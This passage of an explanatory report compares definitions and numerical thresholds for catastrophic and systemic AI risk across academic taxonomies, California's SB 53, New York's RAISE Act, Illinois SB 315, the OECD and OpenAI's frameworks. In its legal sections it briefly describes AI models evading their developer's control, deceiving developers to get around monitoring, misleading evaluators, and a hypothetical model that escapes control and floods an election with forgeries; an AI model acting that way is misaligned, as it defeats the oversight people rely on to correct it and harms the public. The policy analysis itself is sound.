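| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
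| Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major impact | Artificial hate speech, made to train a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| Worse than expected | They expected a major impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust one another |
| Wilful indifference | They expected the risk but did not intend harm | A company keeps a profitable system despite staff warnings that it harms users |
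| Criminal weaponization | They intended harm and were not state actors | Someone adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |
| State weaponization | They intended harm on behalf of a state | An army uses drones for mass killing |

Most of the examples are fictional, but the market crash happened in 2010, when trading algorithms wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

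The type depends heavily on what the creators knew. If the homework company expected its chatbot to help millions of pupils safely, the two million wrong doses count as "worse than expected". If its tests revealed the danger and it released the product anyway, they count as "wilful indifference". If the chatbot was a small research prototype that unexpectedly became popular, they count as "bigger than expected". An investigator would need the company's internal documents to choose between these. The scheme classifies the interior ministry that trains its own model to pick out protesters as state weaponization, a type that includes law enforcement. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves this case out.

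### Is the decision tree exhaustive?

Critch and Russell call their tree exhaustive, and logically it nearly is. Each question has two answers, and each answer leads to a type or to another question, so every societal-scale harm from AI should fall under a type. They admit that being exhaustive proves little. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month was a prime number would also be exhaustive, but it would be useless.

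The decision tree also requires a definite answer to every question, but it has no rule for whose expectation counts when a company's engineers expect a disaster and its directors do not. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention, and they describe diffusion of responsibility as a "hedge" in case their other five types miss something. That type covers harms with no accountable creator, but not harms from a company whose staff disagree, because the company is still a unified group.

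A larger problem for anyone interested in misuse is that the tree's questions concern only the creators. Every attack has a place in the tree, but sometimes under a heading that leaves out the attacker. Suppose a gang uses a general-purpose model, exactly as its developer released it, to shut down hospitals across a country. The gang intends harm but the developer does not, so the attack counts as "worse than expected", or as "wilful indifference" if the developer saw it coming. Even the example of the adapted drone software fits criminal weaponization only if the person who adapted it counts as a creator.

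### Thirteen categories and fifty sources

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) based the list of risks in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* on what other academics had written. They searched three databases for documents that mention AI together with phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "structural harm" or "societal impact". In a trial, about a quarter of the results were relevant, nearly twice the share from a looser search. The full search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all of these and settled disagreements by discussion. This left 112 documents to check thoroughly, of which they kept 86.

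They drew 13 categories of systemic risk from the 86: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. "Control" means AI acting against human interests, and "harms to non-humans" includes the creation of AI that can suffer. A separate list gives 50 sources that cause or contribute to these risks. They include AI's energy consumption, terrorists' access to AI, and "algorithmic monoculture", where a few models dominate and their failures therefore matter more.

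The categories overlap considerably. Large-scale discrimination also violates a fundamental right, and "irreversible change" describes how long damage lasts more than its kind. Some sources of risk are nearly duplicates, such as objectives misaligned with human intentions and indifference to human values. Uuk and colleagues present the taxonomy as a first version based on a rapid review. They record what the literature discusses without judging whether it is plausible, so a category's inclusion doesn't show that it is likely or serious.

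Uuk and colleagues adopt the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, including its requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. In practice, they mainly use its idea of large-scale harm to societies or economies. Their search covered AI in general, and their descriptions of discrimination and environmental harm don't depend on how advanced a model is. A developer could use their 13 categories to find candidate risks but would still have to apply the Act's own test to each one. They also drew on the examples in the Act's preamble. These include a rare indication of size, a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", but the words "up to" mean that it sets no minimum.

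Other lists are much shorter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has only two topics under systemic risks, the labour market and human autonomy. It puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, whereas Uuk and colleagues count both as systemic.

### Intolerable risk

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from a group at Berkeley for companies and governments deciding which risks to refuse. It defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm can come from deliberate misuse, system failures, the unintended consequences of a chain of events, or failures that cascade or happen at the same time.

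Because all these causes fall under one heading, an assessor can call a nationwide blackout intolerable before anyone knows whether a hacker or a bug caused it. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate misuse from mistakes because the two need different defences. Raman and colleagues want to establish when a developer should stop or take stronger precautions, and the cause matters less for that purpose.

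The definition still leaves a lot to judgement. It doesn't specify how bad an event must be to count as "severe", or who decides what is "unwelcome". If chatbots made teenagers less religious, some parents would consider that an intolerable change in values, while others would be pleased.

A model crosses the recommended threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. It crosses the threshold for deception if it can substantially and persistently mislead its evaluators. A developer can test for abilities like these before release. The threshold for economic disruption depends more on the state of society, because it concerns systems that could displace many workers without adequate mitigation and leave large groups with no means to live.

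For discrimination, Raman and colleagues test the model and audit how outcomes differ between groups. In a footnote, they suggest that a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between the groups' rates typically indicates little disparity. If a lender's system approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.7, outside that range. They warn that the ratio means little unless the audit also checks people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

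Most of the other thresholds have no numbers. A template for misinformation, for example, has "x%" and "y%" in place of limits on reach and engagement. The Berkeley group leaves the final limits to regulators and developers, and recommends stopping at a "substantial" increase in risk to leave a margin of safety before a "severe" one. It defines "substantial" loosely, as something greater than detectable, so two developers with the same test results could reach opposite decisions.

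### Severity, reach and spread

"Scale" in these definitions can refer to the severity of one event, the number of people affected, or the way harm spreads through connected systems. The three are easy to confuse because the biggest disasters have all of them. Nerve gas in a single building is severe, but it affects few people and the damage does not spread. An email assistant that makes a billion users slightly warier of their colleagues affects many people, but none of them badly. A fault at a company that settles payments between banks injures nobody at first, but within days shops cannot restock and employers cannot pay wages.

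Severity depends partly on who is harmed. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford to repair may be catastrophic for a poorer one.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, now roughly 800 million people, over a wide area but still allows recovery. It calls a risk existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Not all of the paper's examples of catastrophic risk reach the 10% threshold. One is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system, but only India and China have 800 million inhabitants. The paper also reproduces a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which has separate axes for the number of people affected and the severity of the harm, but none for geographic spread. The first axis runs from a single person to nearly all future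 generations, and the second from barely noticeable harm to death or a permanently ruined life.

The oldest sense of "systemic risk" comes from finance and concerns failures that spread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) quotes a much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, which refers to breakdowns in an entire system, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Under this definition, a bank's heavy losses are a systemic problem only if its failure could bring down other banks.

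Hacker and colleagues extend the idea to AI at four levels. A single model that hundreds of products depend on can fail. Several models can fail together because they share training data or a design. A model can interact with a platform, as when a social network's recommendations spread a harmful image to millions of people. An institution such as a police force can build a biased model into its routine decisions.

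These levels mix two mechanisms that call for different precautions. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, so isolating systems from one another can stop it. That doesn't help when many organisations depend on the same supplier, because a fault there affects all of them at once. Finance already depends on shared suppliers in this way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors are mostly Chinese companies and institutes, cites a 2025 Financial Stability Board finding that a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and pretrained models dominate generative AI.

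*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) focuses on groups of AI agents. Its categories include harmful coalitions between agents, dependence on information the group received early, and conditions that are harmless by themselves but turn simple risks into system-wide ones.

Whether a harm counts as a systemic risk can depend on the definition. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, uses the term for large-scale harm that comes less from AI's own consumption of resources than from its interactions with society and nature. If AI made air freight much cheaper and companies therefore flew more goods, the extra emissions would fit this definition well, but a data centre's electricity use would not. Hacker and colleagues, however, count AI's heavy use of energy and water as a systemic risk in its own right.

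### A thousand deaths in three ways

Suppose an AI controller at a chemical plant fails and releases a gas that kills 1,000 people in one night. Now suppose that 100 million people use a health assistant, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a given year because of its advice:

100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

The two death tolls are equal, but only the plant accident looks like a disaster. The assistant causes fewer than three deaths a day, scattered over many countries. A city with a million users would have about ten such deaths a year, and its doctors might never connect them.

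The arithmetic assumes that the assistant's errors are independent. The same 1 in 100,000 could also be the yearly chance of a fault in the shared model that would kill every user. Such a fault is far-fetched for deaths but less so for milder harm, such as the loss of everyone's records.

| | Plant accident | Separate errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
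| Most likely number of deaths | 1,000 | About 1,000 | 0 |
| Deaths in a very bad year | 1,000 | About 1,100 | 100 million |
| Risk to each user | Does not apply | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Both kinds of risk pose the same personal danger to a user of the assistant, so the user has no reason to prefer one to the other. A government has reason to prefer the risk of scattered deaths, because it can plan for 1,000 of them but not for the loss of 100 million people.

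An assessor who rates the severity of each event separately would record the errors as 1,000 small incidents. Raman and colleagues suggest bands such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, so each incident would fall in the lowest band. They also describe a method that would account for the total harm, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to evaluate medical devices. It considers the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that the malfunction harms a patient and the number of patients exposed.

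A tolerable product can become a societal problem without changing if enough people are exposed to it. With 10,000 users, the assistant would cause about one death in ten years. Critch and Russell give the example of a chatbot that suggests a lunchtime walk in Central Park, which is good advice for one person but terrible if a million people get it on the same day. They want developers to design systems that behave more cautiously as more copies run.

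### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual picture of an AI disaster with harms that make one another worse, unlike separate errors, which only add up. The usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, typically because a superintelligent system pursues the wrong goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

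Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. Faked videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals control networks of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society not already weakened by the earlier harms might have recovered from the same attack.

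One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without anything close to human extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread fast, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies largely recovered. Permanence is also the harder part of the claim to establish.

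Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, so a model that leaves it out is misleading. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share warning signs, much as financial regulators do. The proposal depends on knowing when accumulated damage has become critical, but Kasirzadeh leaves setting those thresholds to later work.

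Grey and Segerie have since divided systemic risks in the same way. Their accumulative risks are the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the lock-in of current values, and people's growing dependence on AI for tasks they once did themselves.

### When a slow harm becomes an event

The philosopher Toby Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, not for "any combination of events that is bad in sum". By that standard, the story set in 2040 contains no catastrophe until the blackout. Kasirzadeh's definition ends with a triggering event, which an investigator could date and report, but the trigger may be fairly minor. A report on the blackout alone would miss most of what went wrong.

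Some harms have no triggering event. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative and look more like climate change than like sudden accidents. Kasirzadeh co-wrote that paper and also wrote with Hacker, so the agreement between these papers is less independent than it seems. However, a World Internet Conference report reaches a similar view. It sorts AI risks into five areas: crime and misuse, false information, critical systems, social and structural effects, and catastrophe. It describes the social and structural effects as building up over time instead of appearing in a single incident.

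It cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 secondary school students. Those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better while they had it, but once they lost access, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. If homework chatbots had a similar effect on a whole country, the loss would be large, but it would not happen on any particular day. Critch and Russell compare this kind of harm to lead in food, which slowly damages minds even though the effect of one meal is undetectable.

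A slow harm can still count as an event if someone sets a time period and a threshold in advance. Economists do this when they define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output. An education ministry could decide that a 10% fall in mathematics scores within five years is an adverse event, even though 9% would be nearly as bad. The cause would still be hard to prove. According to the World Internet Conference, the Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other influences, such as changes in hiring practices.

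The word "event" matters more for some purposes than others. An assessor who follows Kaplan and Garrick can write down a scenario that lasts twenty years. A law that requires a report within days of an incident needs a date to count from, so it will tend to miss slow harms unless it defines one. For this reason, the World Internet Conference recommends quick containment for harms that spread fast, and long-term monitoring with early adjustment for harms that build up.

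### Harm to particular groups

Critics object that labels such as "catastrophic" and "large-scale" draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. Kasirzadeh illustrates the attitude they criticize with a well-known 2023 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hinton said that his worries differed from those of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

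The objection is partly about which risks get funding and regulation. A company that spends its testing budget on bioweapons risks has less left to test whether its model treats disabled job applicants fairly. Hacker and colleagues see the same tendency in the EU's Code of Practice, which mentions discrimination but leaves it off the list of four risks that every signatory must identify. Raman and colleagues accepted a version of the criticism. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious use of dangerous capabilities, but after consulting outside experts they added discrimination and other harms that build up over time.

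Harms to a group are usually considered societal when they accumulate or are correlated. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a story in which employers use a free algorithm to predict which applicants the police are likely to arrest. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them start to steal. The police use the same algorithm, so they watch the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse. No single rejection would count as societal-scale, but together the rejections shut part of the population out of work.

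Hacker and colleagues add that the damage can exceed the sum of the individual cases, because whole groups lose political influence as well as jobs. They also argue that an apology or a software update cannot undo it. In their view, a serious wrong such as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children may not be systemic if it remains exceptional.

They also measure scale differently from Grey and Segerie. For discrimination, the test is whether it affects a substantial portion of a protected group, which need not be a large part of the population. Suppose a minority of 30,000 people lives in the EU and a widely used credit model wrongly rejects 60% of them. Those 18,000 people are only about 0.004% of the EU's population, but they are most of the minority.

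An average can similarly hide a high risk to one group. If all 1,000 people who die because of the health assistant are among 500,000 users with kidney disease, the risk to that group is 1 in 500, although the average for all users is still 1 in 100,000.

The reply is convincing for harms like these, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. It relies on showing that injuries to a group affect society, which does little for a group too small to have that effect. Raman and colleagues suggest, as an example, calling a group of fewer than 500 people "micro" and one of more than 5,000 "large-scale". If a benefits system wrongly cuts off 400 disabled people, they have suffered a serious wrong whether or not it affects the rest of society. A definition of societal-scale risk probably won't protect them, so ordinary rules on safety and rights have to.

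A broader definition also has a drawback for regulators. If discrimination, false answers and energy use all count as systemic risks, nearly every widely used model poses some, and the term no longer helps to decide which companies need the strictest supervision. Hacker and colleagues propose that the law define systemic risk by its effects on people and institutions, and then use a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it or the size of the company to decide who has the heaviest duties. A small developer might then escape those duties even though the law still recognized that its model could harm society.

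## Numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm in law, incident reporting and company policy

Raman and colleagues left most of their limits on intolerable risk for regulators and developers to set. Three US states have since put the same thresholds for catastrophic risk into law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in one of its policies and much higher ones in another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) grades AI incidents without numbers.

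### The elements of California's definition

California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the act.

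"Foreseeable" describes the risk here, not a use or a kind of behaviour, and it appears without the usual "reasonably". The Act does not define "material". Developers therefore know how large the disaster has to be, but not how likely it has to be.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, so it applies even when the developer runs the model only on its own computers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The definition excludes models trained with less computation, whatever their capabilities. The legislature acknowledged that such models might become dangerous and that California might then need another law.

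"Materially contribute" requires only a fairly loose causal link. If terrorists get a model's advice on growing a pathogen but buy the equipment and release the pathogen themselves, the model can still have contributed materially.

Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would exceed the threshold, while exactly 50 casualties would not. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of a company's equipment and the company's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count, which is well below the threshold.

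### Three kinds of conduct

The size of the harm is not enough. The model must also be doing at least one of the following:

1. providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
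3. evading the control of its developer or user.

This covers malicious use unevenly, because a model only has to help a person with a weapon but has to carry out a cyberattack largely by itself. If a gang gives an AI agent the name of a power company and leaves it to do $3 billion of damage, the attack fits the second item. If the gang causes the same damage by directing the model through every step, the attack probably doesn't fit.

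Accidents are even harder to fit into the Act's definition. The legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks from malfunctions as well as from malicious use, but murder and theft normally require a guilty state of mind, and the Act does not specify how to apply that requirement to a model. For example, a model that manages prescriptions for a group of hospitals might confuse two drugs, causing 60 patients to die. A pharmacist who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. On the most natural reading, the 60 deaths would therefore not count as a catastrophe under the Act.

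### What the exclusions do to marginal risk

One of SB 53's three exclusions covers lawful activity by the federal government. Another covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This second exclusion adds little to the main definition.

The exclusion for public information matters more. A risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is a version of marginal risk with a better baseline than the one in NIST's AI 800-1, because a developer can cite sources such as textbooks and websites but not a rival's foundation model that already gives the same help.

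### Reports that do not depend on 50 casualties

SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk mainly determines what a developer has to study and publish. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

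Reporting depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which has four forms:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers or users lose control of a model and it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

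A single injury, such as a broken wrist, is enough for the third form, and the fourth requires no injury. Under the first form, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone has been hurt, whereas the EU's Code of Practice treats such a theft as reportable within five days. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in September 2025 that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

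The second form can be read in two ways when an attack does less harm than expected. Suppose a group uses a model's help to release a nerve agent that could easily have killed hundreds, but the wind changes and 12 people are injured. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the threshold is more than 50 people. A regulator could answer that the foreseeable risk was a mass attack, and that the attack happened even though its results were milder than expected.

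A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### New York and Illinois adopt the same figures

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used its own term, "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the negotiated changes would follow, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

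The amended Act uses "catastrophic risk" instead. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new definition keeps the same general categories of conduct but requires the harm to come from a single incident. The amendment's text, published by the New York State Senate, matches California's definition and exclusions almost word for word.

The two laws differ more on procedure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that it has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. This deadline makes the threshold harder to apply. If a pathogen takes a week to cause symptoms, a developer may know of 15 patients when the 72 hours end and of 80 a few days later. It can file an amended report, but it has to make its first decision based on the 15. New York also allows a penalty of up to $3 million for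 a repeated violation.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition virtually identical to the other two, and argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard because developers release their models nationwide. Of the three, only Illinois requires annual independent third-party audits, starting in 2028.

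### Federal drafts that would replace the state laws

Congress could still replace these definitions. In March 2026 the White House asked it to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law more than most other state AI laws (*Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

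The draft largely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk but leaves out the words "single incident". It also drops the requirement of actual harm from the definition of a critical safety incident, but no longer counts a model that deceives its developer as one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its effect on state laws makes it harmful overall as written.

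Negotiators of a Senate draft want to go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws. The definition of an unsafe model would matter far more under such a law, because a model that met it might never reach the market.

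### The OECD's scale from hazard to disaster

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's terms after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Experts and governments discussed the terms for over 18 months, according to the OECD's article *Name it to tame it*.

An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm can be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes intentional and unintentional misuse.

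The other terms raise or lower the bar:

- An **AI hazard** could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so yet. Near misses belong here.
- A **serious AI incident** involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure.
- An **AI disaster** is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources.

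The OECD uses "hazard" to mean an event or circumstance, whereas safety engineers use it to mean a source of danger. The OECD also defines a "serious hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

The second step closely follows the EU's definition of a serious incident, but Perset and Aranda count a violation of rights only if it is serious, which the EU does not require. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

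The United Nations and the Red Cross and Red Crescent define a disaster by comparing the harm with the victims' capacity to respond. Suppose an AI system that controls a water treatment plant makes a mistake and 45 people need intensive care. That may be a disaster in a remote town with one small hospital, but probably not in a city with thousands of hospital beds. California's threshold is based on the number of casualties, so 45 would fall short of it in both places.

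That flexibility makes the term hard to use as a legal trigger. Officials may need days to find out whether a town can cope and may disagree about whether help from the next town counts as part of the first town's own resources. The OECD's terms have not produced agreement among researchers either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025.

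### Two thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which a footnote defines as economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands of people killed or gravely injured. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures also address smaller harms.

Severity is one of five criteria a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it most closely. There must also be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The outcome must be "net new", meaning nobody could achieve it on that scale, or at that cost, with existing tools such as those available in 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed these criteria.

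OpenAI uses 2021 as a fixed baseline, which NIST's guidance on marginal risk lacks. A drawback of the last criterion is that it excludes harms that build up slowly while a remedy is still possible, even if nobody applies the remedy.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework defines systemic risk as including a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. This definition leaves out serious injuries, which California counts, so ten deaths and 60 serious injuries would pass the state's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may not matter much, because OpenAI also commits to managing catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

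OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the newer document did not replace it. The newer document warns that the framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If the framework's "thousands" means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, its threshold is about 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money.

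Other developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also write their own safety policies. But any developer that exceeds California's thresholds for computing power and revenue must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk as the state defines it, even if the developer prefers a higher threshold for harm in its own decisions.

### The figures compared

| Framework | What it counts | Level | Time window | Causal link |
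|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | People killed or seriously injured, or property damaged or lost | More than 50 people or $1 billion | None, but a single incident | Model materially contributes, through listed conduct |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Deaths, serious injuries or major property damage | Largely as in the state laws | None, and no "single incident" | Largely as in the state laws |
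| OECD serious incident | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | One death, or "serious" harm | None; can be a series of events | Direct or indirect |
| OECD disaster | Disruption of a community or society | May test or exceed its capacity to cope | None; can be brief or long-lasting | Direct or indirect |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | People killed or gravely injured, or economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | None, but immediate or irremediable | Plausible path that frontier AI makes possible |
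| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | Deaths, or property damage and losses | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | None, but a single incident | Model materially contributes |

None of these definitions limits the period over which harm is counted, for example to deaths within a year. The deadlines in the state laws limit only how long a developer may wait before reporting.

### What a number settles before an event

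A numerical threshold is most useful once harm has occurred. If investigators count 63 casualties and the threshold is lower, a company can't argue that the event was not severe. A shared threshold also means that companies are referring to the same size of disaster in their published assessments. By contrast, under the five-level scale that Barrett and colleagues took from NIST, a single death and a pandemic can both count as "severe or catastrophic".

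A numerical threshold is much less decisive before an event than after it. Suppose experts estimate that Model A has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a chemical attack that harms 60 people. They estimate that Model B has a 0.9% chance per year of contributing to an attack of that size and a 0.1% chance of contributing to one that harms 5,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 50 casualties | 1% | 1% |
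| Chance of at least 2,000 casualties | 0 | 0.1% |
| Average casualties a year | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 | 0.009 × 60 + 0.001 × 5,000 = 5.54 |

California's threshold doesn't distinguish between the two models, although B's average is about nine times higher. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a threshold is one point on the risk curve, and all outcomes beyond it count the same. The models do differ at OpenAI's higher threshold, which is a second point on the curve. A developer that used both thresholds would learn more than one that used either alone.

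The experts may also disagree about the 1%. One might put the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Agreeing on the threshold of 50 doesn't resolve that difference, and SB 53 doesn't establish which of these risks is "material".

Developers test models for dangerous abilities instead of predicting deaths. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risks if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Developers use the number of deaths to help choose which abilities to test for, and the test results to determine when they must act. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds.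 Applying a numerical threshold for deaths therefore depends largely on the company's judgement.

### Losses spread over many incidents

The condition of a single incident matters most for fraud and theft. Say an AI agent acting without supervision tricks three million people into paying $400 each:

3,000,000 × $400 = $1.2 billion

This passes the threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but falls far short if each victim counts as a separate one. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", but a court would probably accept that one agent following one plan caused one incident. That would be harder to argue if five unconnected gangs each ran a copy of the model that stole $240 million.

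The Great American AI Act's draft definition would avoid this argument, since it doesn't require a single incident. But without a time window, the total can keep growing for as long as people use the model. Thefts of $100 million a year would pass $1 billion in the eleventh year, and it seems odd to call them catastrophic only then. A limit such as $1 billion within 12 months would solve both problems, though it would add another arbitrary number.

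Perset and Aranda account for harm that accumulates by including a "series of events" in their definitions, and they note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. They can leave the details open because a serious incident under the OECD's definition does not by itself oblige a company to do anything.

The state laws also don't combine their two measures. An attack that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property doesn't count because it falls just below both limits, but one that seriously injures 51 people and destroys no property does.

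### Harms that are hard to count

Perset and Aranda observe that financial losses and the number of victims are easier to quantify than reputational and psychological harms. A threshold set in casualties and dollars gives these harms a value of zero. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and publishes thousands of forged recordings during an election, and the country has to hold the vote again. The model's conduct fits the third item on California's list. But nobody has been injured, and the cost of a second vote is not property damage and in most places would be far below $1 billion.

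OpenAI's newer policy includes harmful manipulation, as the EU's Code of Practice requires. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. It has not set tiers for manipulation like those it uses for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Death counts would not help to set such tiers, and nobody has proposed an obvious substitute, such as the number of voters deceived.

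### Where the figures came from

The legislature adopted the figure of 50 late. In mid-2025 SB 53 still referred to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Act's findings explain why the state wants reports on catastrophic risks, but not why the threshold is 50 people or $1 billion.

The ratio of the financial threshold to the casualty threshold varies widely. A threshold of $1 billion or 100 people worked out to $10 million per casualty, and the current $1 billion or 50 people works out to $20 million. On the lowest reading of OpenAI's older threshold, the ratio is $200 billion ÷ 2,000, or $100 million. The drafters didn't necessarily mean to put a price on a life, since either kind of harm is enough by itself. But a higher ratio makes it harder for purely financial harm to qualify,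 relative to casualties.

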